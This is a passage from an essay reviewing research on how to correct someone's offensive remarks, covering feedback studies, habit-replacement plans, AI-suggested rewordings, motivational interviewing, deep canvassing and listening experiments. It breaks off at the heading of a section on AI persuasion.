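The replies in the first experiment told senders that their words hurt people, but expressed no sympathy for the senders themselves. People still often cite the experiment as evidence that being kind to someone who has posted abuse is effective. *Behind the Counter* (2024) credits the deletions to counterspeech with "an empathetic tone", while *Hatred Stems from Ignorance!* (2024) describes the same replies as "using empathy as a shaming technique". The replies may have made some senders ashamed, but the experiment did not measure shame.

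The closest thing to such sympathy was in the second experiment, where the example of a disapproving reply began "I understand you're angry". Disapproving replies had the weakest evidence of success of any group, raising deletions by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But this is a poor test of kindness, because the rest of the example scolded the offender and asked for respectful language.

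In the first experiment, the empathy replies outperformed only a warning and pictures of animals. That result is too limited to support Kim and colleagues' advice that chatbots should base feedback on empathy because it had proved the most effective way to reduce offensive speech.

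## Proposing a better alternative

A colleague may accept that their remark about the new manager was hurtful but still be disappointed about the job and not know how else to say so. The person correcting them can help by suggesting something better to say or do. Kim and colleagues took this part of their advice from classroom research, but studies of habits and of online arguments are also relevant.

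### From the classroom to the office

Hattie and Timperley want feedback to answer three questions: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (progress towards it) and "Where to next?" "That's sexist, and you shouldn't say it" mainly answers the second. A corrector could answer all three by saying, "We should judge her on her work, and you put the whole thing down to her sex. If you think the other candidate had more experience, talk about that."

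Hattie and Timperley also separate feedback about a pupil's work, or how the pupil approached it, from feedback about the pupil as a person. They consider personal feedback the least effective, even praise such as "You are a great student", because it contains so little information about the work. It can also weaken useful comments. They cite an experiment by Ruth Butler (1988) in which pupils learned from written comments alone, but not from comments accompanied by marks or praise. If corrections work the same way, calling the colleague a sexist is a poor way to change what they say, and flattering them first may not help either.

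But a pupil who hands in an essay expects comments, whereas the colleague never asked for any and may not share the corrector's goal. Feedback works better when people are committed to the goal, and Hattie and Timperley warn that even teachers too often take this commitment for granted.

People who learn that they have not met a goal can also abandon it, make it vaguer, or lower it. The colleague can easily do this by saying that the remark was only a joke or that everyone talks that way, and nobody will mark them down for it.

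Even willing learners may not apply feedback to new situations. Hattie and Timperley describe a study by Thompson (1998) in which people improved only on the questions they had received feedback about. Similarly, a colleague who learns what to say about this manager could still make the old remark about the next woman who gets promoted.

### When feedback makes people do worse

Hattie and Timperley estimated that feedback raises achievement by 0.79 SD on average, about twice the typical effect of the other influences on schooling they compared it with. Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), combined 607 results, many from outside classrooms. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 SD on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

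Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their failures had a different effect, on average, from telling them about their successes. They proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. Their results, as Hattie and Timperley present them, fit this idea. Feedback that posed little threat to self-esteem improved performance by 0.47 SD, compared with 0.08 SD for feedback that posed a serious threat. Feedback designed to discourage people lowered performance by 0.14 SD.

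This is a problem for anyone correcting an offensive remark. A wrong answer in arithmetic reveals little about a pupil's character, but most people would take an accusation of sexism as a judgement of theirs. A suggestion may help by moving the conversation from what kind of person the colleague is to what they could say about the appointment. That is an inference from studies of performance, in which nobody was accused of prejudice.

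In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the individual studies behind the earlier reviews and combined 994 results from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55 SD, or 0.48 SD after they removed 35 extreme results, and 17% of the effects were negative. They attribute the difference from the earlier figure of 0.79 mainly to leaving out studies that lacked the necessary data or did not deal with learning in education. Some of the older figures were also implausible, such as an effect of almost 12 SD in one meta-analysis for music used as a reward.

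Feedback worked better when it contained more information:

| Type of feedback | What it contains | Number of results | Average effect, in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | Little beyond approval or disapproval | 39 | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Corrective | Whether the answer was right, and usually the right answer | 238 | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| High-information | The same, plus help with monitoring one's attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.15) |

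Scowling at the colleague would be in the first row, and suggesting what to say instead would be closer to the second. For the third, a corrector might add, "You tend to say these things when you're annoyed, so give it a day before you talk about the appointment," though few people would take this well from a coworker.

The table compares different studies, so the differences may not be due only to the type of feedback. High-information feedback also combines several kinds of help, so we can't tell how much the proposed alternative contributed. Most of the outcomes were test scores and other measures of learning. The evidence is weakest for behaviour in class, which is the outcome most like making fewer offensive remarks and the one that matters most to someone correcting a speaker. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect on behaviour of 0.48 SD from 30 results, but the confidence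 interval ran from −0.09 to 1.06.

### Replacing a habit or just forbidding it

Some offensive remarks are partly habit. The colleague may say much the same thing whenever a woman gets promoted, without much thought. Psychologists have tested whether people are better at breaking a habit when they plan a replacement or when they only plan to stop.

Most of this research uses implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "If I am in situation X, then I will do Y." *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) gives the example of a teacher who wants to stay friendly towards a student who keeps making outrageous requests. She can plan not to get upset, plan to answer in a friendly way, or plan to ignore the request. The colleague could similarly plan to avoid mentioning the manager's sex, to talk about the candidates' experience, or to stay out of conversations about the appointment.

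Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues (2011), in *Planning what not to eat*, tested if-then plans on unhealthy eating habits. Some participants made a plan of the form "if this happens, then I will not do that." They had the unwanted habit more on their minds and were more likely to act on it than people who planned a replacement or had only a general intention. This rebound was most likely when the habit was strong.

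A probable reason is that people have to think of something to plan not to do it. To remember "don't mention that she's a woman", the colleague has to keep in mind that she is a woman. A replacement gives them something else to think about. In three further experiments, Adriaanse, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking Habits With Implementation Intentions*, found that the habitual response normally came to mind more readily than the alternative in the situation that triggered it. After people had planned to use the alternative, the habitual response no longer came to mind more readily.

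Hattie and Timperley describe a similar finding from classroom research. In an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues (1985), some students received only the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, while others were also told why the remaining options were wrong. Those given only the correct answer did better later. The researchers suspected that discussing the mistakes had made students more likely to remember them.

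The evidence is too weak to conclude that "don't say that" makes people say it more. *Inhibitory control hinders habit change*, an experiment on learned sequences of responses, also found that holding back an old response seemed to strengthen it by 0.45 SD. But the experiment had less statistical power than planned, and the researchers called for others to repeat it. Research on confrontation suggests the opposite, since people usually used fewer stereotypes after someone objected to their stereotyping.

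Some of the correctors in that research proposed an alternative, though without calling it one. Chaney and colleagues' experimenter both objected to stereotypes and suggested "bartender" as a replacement, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

People in the habit experiments also made their own plans, whereas the colleague would be getting one from somebody else. This matters because plans mostly help people do what they already want to do. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of implementation intentions and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated. Silicon Canals, summarising another review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, reports that plans to exercise had almost no effect on groups with little intention of exercising.

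A suggestion is therefore most likely to help a speaker who already regrets the remark, or who keeps making such remarks despite wanting to stop. A colleague who sees nothing wrong with blaming the manager's sex has no use for a plan to avoid it, however well the corrector words it, so the corrector has to object to the remark before suggesting an alternative.

Even a speaker who wants to change may need time to break the habit. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2024) followed 194 adults who wanted to weaken a habit of smoking, drinking, snacking or sitting too much. Each participant picked a situation that set off the habit, such as drinking coffee in the morning, and then chose to replace the habit, hold it back, or avoid the situation. Every day for about twelve weeks, they rated how automatic the habit felt. The decline took from 1 to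 65 days to level off in the cases where the researchers could estimate it.

Because participants chose their own strategy, the study doesn't show which one works best. It does suggest that proposing an alternative once at lunch will rarely be enough, even for someone who takes it seriously. Linking the alternative to the moment when the colleague needs it may help, as in "When someone brings up the appointment, talk about what the panel was looking for."

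Sometimes there is no obvious replacement. *How Not to Fall for the White Bear*, a study of why people do what they have planned not to do, mentions stereotypes as a case where negation may be the only sensible option. If the colleague has just said that women can't manage people, the corrector has no better version of that opinion to offer. An insulting word is easier to replace, since the colleague can use the manager's name instead.

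### Suggesting changes before a message goes out

The closest evidence on speech itself comes from software that intervenes while people are writing. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in the United States in October 2022 and paired them with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. The pairs discussed the subject in an online chat, and in a randomly chosen set of conversations, GPT-3 gave suggestions to one of the two people.

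The software held back that person's first message of more than four words and offered three other versions. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the last was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them, or send the original message. The software then did the same at every other turn. It interrupted even when the message was already civil.

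People accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time. Of the accepted suggestions, 40% were the polite kind, and the other two kinds made up 30% each. The new messages contained more positive words, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement than the ones they replaced.

These changes mainly benefited the partners of the people who received prompts. When someone had received at least one prompt, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns and let them express their views, and about 6 points higher when the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned prompts. The people who received the prompts didn't clearly rate the conversation any higher, but their willingness to respect opponents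 rose by about as much as their partners'.

The figures for longer conversations need some caution. Only 44% of participants were in a chat that ran its full length. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people whose chats had lasted equally long without suggestions, which is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. Several checks supported this assumption. When the researchers contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no sign that any of the effects had lasted.

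The acceptance rate is the most encouraging result for a corrector. People will often let someone else reword what they were about to say, at least when the offer is private, comes before anyone has read the message, and doesn't accuse them of anything. They could also still send their own words, which may have reduced reactance. But the colleague has already spoken, so a suggestion implies that the first version was wrong.

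Accepting a rewording also takes only a click, so it doesn't show that the person learned anything. The experiment measured how people wrote with the software's help, and the main results don't show whether they wrote more politely on their own afterwards. A colleague corrected at lunch would have to remember the suggested wording and say it themselves.

Twitter tried something similar with messages much more like the colleague's remark. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which software checked tweets for offensive language before users posted them. Some users saw a prompt asking them to reconsider, and could revise the tweet, delete it or post it anyway. Others saw no prompt. Users posted most of the prompted tweets unchanged, but revised or abandoned roughly three in ten.

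Users in the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those in the control group. Some of the reduction came from the tweets that had set off the prompt, and some came from users writing fewer offensive tweets later. Their prompted tweets also drew fewer offensive replies. The effect is small, but it was measured in what people actually posted, and few other studies of correction have found any change in behaviour after the first message.

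Twitter's prompt did not offer a better version of the tweet. This suggests that some people can find other words for themselves, or decide to say nothing, if something makes them pause. But we also can't tell from either experiment what proposing an alternative adds. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who are about to post something offensive to reconsider, offer only some of them a rewording as well, and compare what the two groups write the following week.

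### What kind of alternative to propose

Someone correcting a speaker can suggest another wording, another way to meet the need behind the remark, or another topic. Research on feedback and habits seldom separates these alternatives, though each requires the speaker to give up something different.

| Alternative | What the corrector might say | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Another wording | "If you think the other candidate had more experience, say that." | Whether the colleague still believes her sex decided it |
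| Another way to meet the need | "If you want to know why you didn't get it, ask the panel for feedback." | What the colleague says about her in the meantime |
| Another topic | "Let's talk about the move to the new office." | Whether the remark was wrong |

A different wording is the easiest alternative to propose, because the corrector only has to listen to the remark. It suits a speaker who has expressed a fair complaint unfairly. The suggestions in Argyle and colleagues' experiment were rewordings.

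Suggesting another way to meet the need behind the remark goes further, because the colleague may stop making the remark once they no longer have a reason to. The panel's feedback, for example, could explain the decision or at least give them something to work on. But the corrector has to know what the need is, so it makes sense to ask a question before suggesting anything. The colleague may want an explanation, sympathy, or a laugh from the rest of the table, and advice about contacting the panel only helps with the first.

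Changing the topic demands the least of both people and may spare the new manager hearing more. It resembles one of the strategies in the study by Edgren and colleagues, avoiding the situation, and has the same weakness, since the colleague is likely to hear about the appointment again. It also isn't a correction unless the corrector objects first. Otherwise the colleague may not notice that anyone minded, and a user who insults a chatbot may not notice either if the chatbot only changes the subject.

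### Polite contempt and unwanted advice

Rewording a remark can make it more acceptable without making it fairer. The colleague could replace "They only hired her because she's a woman" with "I respect the panel's decision, but I do feel that her being a woman was what really mattered." This version includes an acknowledgement and some hedging, so it would probably score well for receptiveness, but it makes the same claim about the manager on the same evidence.

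Argyle and colleagues deliberately avoided changing people's opinions. They found that the reworded messages covered the same topics as the originals, and that the suggestions did not change views on gun laws any more than an ordinary conversation did. They welcomed this because people in a democracy are entitled to disagree about gun laws, and software should not decide the matter for them. But when the opinion itself is insulting, a tool that keeps the opinion and makes the wording polite helps the speaker avoid the consequences. Other people may also find the polite version harder to object to, and software that detects abusive language is more likely to miss it.

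A corrector can check for this by imagining the new manager hearing the suggested version. If it said the other candidate had more experience, she might disagree, but she could point to her own record. She could do little to answer a claim that she got the job because she is a woman, however politely it was worded.

Suggestions can also irritate the speaker. Saying "Perhaps you could try saying something kind about her?" to the colleague treats them like a small child. Advice is also likely to sound condescending when it is obvious, addresses a need the speaker doesn't have, or makes light of a real grievance. In Kim and colleagues' dataset, one worker made light of a woman's grievance by politely advising her to forgive the relatives who had thrown her out.

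Researchers have not directly tested which suggestions speakers find condescending, but studies of rewards offer some related evidence. Hattie and Timperley cite a meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues (1999), which found that rewards undermined students' interest in a task, most of all when the teacher said that they had performed as they "should". If even approval can do harm when it sounds controlling, "What you should have said is…" is probably a poor way to begin. "You could ask the panel what they were looking for" offers the same kind of help but leaves the decision to the colleague.

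A chatbot may have more trouble proposing a good alternative than a person would. It can produce a suggestion for every complaint, even when the user only wanted to be angry for a minute, and it usually knows much less about the user's situation than a colleague would. Researchers have tried chatbots that advise people on how to post more civilly. A user who has asked for help wording an email about an appointment may welcome a fairer sentence, since they were already looking for suggestions.

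## Longer conversations that combine the tactics

A single reply gives a speaker little time to reconsider. Counsellors and political campaigners have developed longer conversations that combine questions, empathy and sometimes suggestions, and researchers have followed some participants for months. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor uses questions and reflective listening to draw out a person's own reasons for changing. In deep canvassing, a campaigner listens to a voter without judging what they say, and the two exchange personal stories.

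### How motivational interviewing works

The psychologist William Miller introduced motivational interviewing in 1983 for people with alcohol problems. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) describes four overlapping parts. The counsellor builds a working relationship with the client, focuses on a problem, draws out the client's wish to change, and helps plan the change.

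The method assumes that most clients have mixed feelings about changing. A heavy drinker may worry about his health but look forward to evenings at the pub. If the counsellor argues for drinking less, the drinker is likely to defend going to the pub. According to *Behavior change*, a review of theories of motivation, clients often take well-meant advice as an attack on their freedom if the person giving it overlooks these mixed feelings.

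Counsellors therefore try to get clients to make the argument for change themselves. They listen for "change talk", such as "I'd sleep better if I drank less", and "sustain talk", such as "It's the only way I can relax." The theory is that people find their own words more persuasive than other people's, and *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* calls this idea central to the method.

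| Technique | What the counsellor does | What a corrector could say to the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Asks something that "yes" or "no" can't answer | "How would you like to be getting on with her by the summer?" |
| Simple reflection | Rephrases what the person said | "You're angry about the appointment." |
| Complex reflection | Adds a meaning the person hasn't put into words | "You want people to judge you on your work, and you're not sure the panel did." |
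| Affirmation | Recognises a strength or an effort | "You've been patient with every new person you've trained." |
| Asking permission | Checks that advice is welcome before giving it | "Could I tell you how that remark came across to me?" |

According to *Evidence for motivational interviewing in educational settings among medical schools*, confrontation, persuasion and unsolicited advice all breach the method. This rules out saying "That's sexist, and you shouldn't say it." A counsellor can give advice without taking over the conversation by asking permission first, but a corrector who asks also has to accept "no" for an answer.

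An elaboration question such as "What makes you think that was the reason?" could be a mistake in this kind of conversation, because it invites more sustain talk from the colleague. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, patients answered with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. When the questions covered both sides, sustain talk fell to 19% and change talk rose to 36%. Patients replied neutrally to about nine out of ten affirmations.

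Therapists may have asked about missed doses when patients were already reluctant, so the wording of the questions may not explain all of the difference. But the pattern fits Crawford and Ruscio's finding that people who listed reasons for a political position tended to hold it more strongly afterwards. Asking the colleague how they would like to work with the manager at least gives them something else to talk about.

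### Effects on drinking and other habits

Research on motivational interviewing has an advantage over most research on correction because it has usually measured what people did later. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) combined 93 randomised trials involving 22,776 people. Thirty of the trials used a single session, and sessions lasted from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours. The table gives the average reduction in alcohol or drug use in standard deviations (SDs), with "n.s." for differences that were not statistically significant.

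| Compared with | Straight afterwards | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

Usual treatment in these trials meant telling people their screening results, advising them to stop, and giving them educational material. Counsellors who had learned to avoid unsolicited advice did little better than people who gave it, and slightly worse at first. This is some evidence against the idea that people change mainly because someone approached them tactfully.

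The reviewers had limited confidence in these figures, partly because 69 of the 93 trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 119 studies that was somewhat more favourable, with an average advantage of 0.22 SD over alternative treatments. The paper also mentions versions run by chatbots. Frost and colleagues looked at 104 reviews covering drinking, smoking, exercise and other health behaviour. They found moderate-quality evidence of a benefit in only 11 of 155 pooled comparisons. These benefits were small and mostly measured within six months.

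### Which part of the interview matters

Supporters of motivational interviewing explain its effects in two ways. Clients may change because the counsellor steers them towards change talk, or because the counsellor is empathetic and accepting. The second explanation is closer to the advice to show a speaker empathy.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues tested both explanations in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (2018), using 36 studies of 3,025 clients. Observers had counted what counsellors and clients said in sessions. Counsellors who used more of the recommended techniques heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55), but also more sustain talk (0.40). Longer sessions contain more of both, so the researchers also compared proportions. Counsellors who kept more closely to the method heard a slightly higher proportion of change talk (0.11).

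Clients with a higher proportion of change talk later drank less or otherwise behaved less riskily, but the correlation was only 0.16, which means that this proportion accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in outcomes (0.16²). The amount of change talk alone did not predict the outcome, whereas clients who produced more sustain talk did worse (a correlation of 0.19). It may therefore be more important to avoid drawing out arguments against change than to collect arguments for it. However, clients who have already decided to keep drinking probably talk differently, so sustain talk may only be a sign of what they were going to do anyway.

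Magill and colleagues did not find that clients of more empathetic counsellors changed more. This is weak evidence against empathy, because most counsellors in clinical trials have similar training and may not differ much in empathy. The researchers recommended studying the question in ordinary practice instead.

In *Dismantling Motivational Interviewing* (2017), Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers to full motivational interviewing, a version that kept the warmth and listening but left out the steering, or no therapy. The two therapy groups had four sessions over eight weeks. All three groups cut down their drinking by about the same amount. An earlier study by the same researchers also found no benefit over the group without therapy, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce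 alcohol use*.

If neither ingredient added anything, the experiment can't show which one matters. All the participants were looking for treatment, and many may have been about to cut down anyway.

### Clients have a reason to change

The biggest obstacle to using motivational interviewing for correction is probably that the speaker may have no reason to feel conflicted about the remark. A heavy drinker suffers from his own drinking, but the colleague's remark mainly hurts the new manager.

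Not every client asks for help. The studies that Magill and colleagues combined included patients whom researchers approached in emergency departments and students whose universities had sent them for breaking alcohol rules. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and weren't seeking treatment. The adolescents seldom said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but those who said so were less likely to abstain over the next three months. Even clients who hadn't asked for help had their own health or their place at university to think about.

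The colleague may also have something at stake, such as a good relationship with the new manager or a reputation for fairness, which the corrector could ask about. But if the colleague sees no conflict between being fair and making the remark, the corrector can't supply a reason to change without breaking the rule against persuasion. Clients know they are talking to a counsellor, whereas a colleague who notices a coworker using counselling techniques over lunch may feel manipulated. The reviews by Cochrane, Magill and Frost covered health and risky behaviour, so they don't show whether the method makes people less likely to insult others.

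### A doorstep conversation, step by step

Deep canvassers, by contrast, approach people who haven't asked to discuss anything. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the technique after losing the campaign against Proposition 8, which made same-sex marriage illegal in California. A prominent study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that it worked unusually well, but the journal *Science* later retracted their paper.

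The evidence now comes from newer experiments. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers knocked on doors in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and followed these steps:

1. The canvasser told the voter that they might have to vote on whether to repeal the law, and asked for their view and the reasons for it.
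2. The canvasser showed a video with arguments on both sides and explained what "transgender" meant. Transgender canvassers mentioned that they were transgender themselves.
3. The canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter negatively for being different.
4. The canvasser encouraged the voter to see how that experience might help them understand a transgender person's life.
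5. The canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

In the first step, the canvasser asks the voter to elaborate. The next two steps add information and a memory, and the fourth is analogical perspective-taking, which Gennaro and colleagues tried to fit into a tweet. The canvasser never tells the voter they have said something wrong.

The researchers had recruited the voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, so few people would have connected their answers with the visit. They randomly assigned some households to a conversation about recycling instead. In total, 501 voters came to the door. Those who talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked about recycling. For comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5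 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there after three months. Both transgender canvassers and other canvassers had an effect.

Support for the law took longer to differ between the two groups, whose answers were similar after three days and three weeks. From the sixth week, the survey defined "transgender" for everyone, and the canvassed voters were then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. They remained more supportive after seeing an advertisement attacking such laws. The delay suggests that some voters hadn't connected the law with the people they had discussed.

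### What happened without the stories

The Miami experiment tested the whole conversation, so any part of it could have produced the effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) removed some of the parts. Their first experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, when politicians were arguing bitterly about immigration.

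In the full version, canvassers asked voters for their opinion on policies towards immigrants living in the country illegally. They talked about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about the voter's experience with immigrants. They also asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. If voters said something hostile, the canvassers did not object. They had been trained to make it clear that "we're not there to judge them". Near the end, they corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported the policies.

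The short version left out the exchange of stories but kept the discussion of misconceptions and the arguments. A third group had a one-minute conversation about something else. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters across the three groups.

The table also includes two experiments on attitudes to transgender people. Effects are in standard deviations, averaged over the follow-up surveys, relative to a conversation on another subject.

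| Conversation | Average length | Effect on prejudice | Effect on policy views | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 3–6 months |
| Immigration, without stories | 5 minutes | None detected | None detected | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, with a video and personal stories | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, with a video only | 7.7 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1 month |
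| Transgender people, with personal stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 month |

The conversations with stories changed attitudes a little, and the effect lasted for months. With an effect of 0.08 SD, a randomly chosen canvassed voter has about a 52% chance of holding more favourable views than a randomly chosen voter from the comparison group. Canvassed voters were 4.7 percentage points more likely to strongly support legal status for immigrants who had come as children and finished high school in the United States. That is one extra strong supporter for about every 21 voters who came to the door (1 / 0.047). These figures include people who soon ended the conversation, and Kalla and Broockman estimate larger effects for those who took part.

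The arguments and corrections had no detectable effect without the stories. Someone who answers the colleague with statistics about women in management may be wasting their time. But the full conversation differed in several ways at once. It was more than twice as long, and voters heard stories, told their own, and had someone listen to them without judging.

The second experiment, which reached 1,858 voters, helps separate these parts. Some canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets. They discussed it with the voter but did not ask for the voter's own story. Of these voters, 12% told one anyway, compared with 69% in the group whose canvassers asked. The two versions had similar effects, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a meaningful difference.

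Voters may therefore not need to recall being treated badly themselves, although the Miami researchers had thought such recall was important. The same two researchers later distinguished several uses of stories in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), and their evidence supported perspective-getting. For the colleague, that would mean hearing what happened to a particular woman after people said she owed her promotion to her sex.

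### The same conversation with and without good listening

Even the canvassers who showed the video had listened without judging, so voters may have accepted the stories because they felt that the canvasser respected them. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Listen for a change?* by varying the story and the listening separately.

Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States, again about illegal immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening while the participant gave their opinions. This created four groups: story and listening, story only, listening only, and neither.

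With these groups, researchers can calculate how much listening adds to the story:

extra persuasion = (story and listening − listening only) − (story only − neither)

Each term is the average attitude in that group. If people accept a story more readily from someone who has listened to them, the result should be positive.

Participants who heard the story became less prejudiced and more supportive of immigrants, and the change lasted at least five weeks. When the canvasser also listened to them, participants thought better of the canvasser and thought more about what they had heard, but the story was just as persuasive without the listening. Roni Porat of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem led the research with Santoro and two others. The university's summary, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, suggests that what people say may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

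This is the clearest test of whether empathy toward the speaker helps to change an opinion, and the empathy didn't help. A story that could evoke empathy for the target did change opinions. The result agrees with the vaccine experiments by Minson and colleagues, in which hesitant people preferred supporters who sounded receptive but didn't find them more persuasive. It also makes it more likely that the stories, rather than the canvassers' patience, produced the earlier doorstep results.

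The result doesn't mean that a corrector can be contemptuous, because a professional canvasser who isn't practising high-quality listening is presumably still polite. Listening may also help keep a reluctant person in the conversation. Someone who has joined a video call for a study will probably stay for the story, but the colleague at lunch can leave.

### When listening alone softens an opinion

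Other experiments, many of them by the psychologist Guy Itzchakov and his colleagues, have found that good listening can change opinions even when the listener says very little. *Listening and attitude change* (DeMarree, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines high-quality listening as paying attention, trying to understand, and showing that one cares about or accepts the speaker, whether or not one agrees.

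In a typical experiment, a participant talks about a topic for about ten minutes. The listener is either a research assistant who listens very well or moderately well, or another participant, whom the researchers may distract. People who are listened to well tend to express less extreme opinions afterwards and to notice more points on both sides. When they talk about a group they dislike, they become less prejudiced. DeMarree and colleagues think good listeners make people feel safe enough to admit their views are inconsistent.

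Moin, Itzchakov and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, tried this with 320 people from dozens of countries who had applied for a course run by the BBC and the British Council. Each pair chose a subject on which they disagreed, such as whether marriage is essential to a healthy society. They took turns to speak and listen for five minutes each, then talked together for another five. Some participants had this conversation after six hours of training in listening, and others before the training began.

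On a scale from 1 to 7, trained participants rated how much the conversation had changed their attitude at 4.29 on average, compared with 3.32 for untrained participants. The difference was 0.54 SD, far larger than any effect in the canvassing experiments. Trained participants also felt closer to their partners and learned more about themselves, but they were no less defensive.

The comparison with canvassing is misleading because Moin and colleagues asked only one question, about whether people felt they had changed. They did not measure opinions before and after, so the answers don't show how far anyone moved or in which direction. Participants had also just spent six hours on a course about keeping an open mind, which gave them an obvious reason to say they had been open-minded. Both partners had taken the course, so the study can't separate the effect of being listened to well from the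 effect of the training itself.

The better-controlled listening experiments are harder to reconcile with the result from Santoro and colleagues. One difference is that the listener in the listening experiments does not try to persuade anyone. DeMarree and colleagues pointed this out before the video experiment appeared, and warned that people might see attentive listening as a tactic if the listener was trying to persuade them. It could then make them more guarded.

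The studies also measure different kinds of change. Suppose one person scores +3 on a scale of support for immigrants and another scores −3. After a good listener hears them both, they move to +2 and −2. Both opinions are less extreme, but the average is still zero. A researcher who measures how extreme opinions are would report an effect, while one who measures average support would find none. This can't be the whole explanation, because some listening experiments found less prejudice against a particular group.

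Much like the canvasser, someone correcting the colleague wants to move their opinion in one direction, and the colleague can usually tell. If the corrector could listen with no aim, the colleague might reach a milder opinion of the manager unprompted, but might also take the silence for agreement.

### Letting the remark pass

A drawback of deep canvassing is that canvassers leave hostile remarks unchallenged. This may do little harm on a stranger's doorstep, but in an office the new manager could overhear the remarks from the next table. Bak's advice to White people to name prejudice directly suggests that many targets would want someone to object.

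Kalla and Broockman argue that condemning people makes them more resistant to persuasion, but accept that it may be important for discouraging bad behaviour. This fits Wood and colleagues' finding that confrontation reduces stereotyping but hardly changes prejudiced beliefs (0.06 SD).

On beliefs, however, the canvassers did not clearly do better. Their conversations about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.07 SD, almost the same amount. Kalla and Broockman could distinguish this from no change partly because they surveyed more than a thousand voters and adjusted for the voters' earlier answers. A stronger argument for canvassing is that they followed ordinary voters for months, whereas most confrontation experiments tested students within minutes. The canvassing experiments relied on surveys, so they don't show whether anyone stopped insulting immigrants or transgender people.

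A corrector may be able to use both approaches. They could say "That's not fair to her" at lunch, then tell the colleague about another woman's experience when the two of them are alone and have ten minutes. The colleague might be less willing to listen after the objection, or might take the story more seriously because of it. An experiment could test this by having canvassers tell the same story in every conversation, but first object to hostile remarks in a randomly chosen half.

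## Whether the tactics work when an AI uses them to change opinions

Researchers who want to compare styles of conversation usually have to train canvassers or counsellors and rely on them to keep to the script. It is much cheaper to instruct a language model to interview some people and argue with others. Most of the resulting experiments measured opinions on politics or conspiracy theories before and after a typed conversation. They are therefore good evidence about whether a gentler style changes minds, but they can tell us little about whether anyone stops making offensive remarks.

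### An interview or an argument

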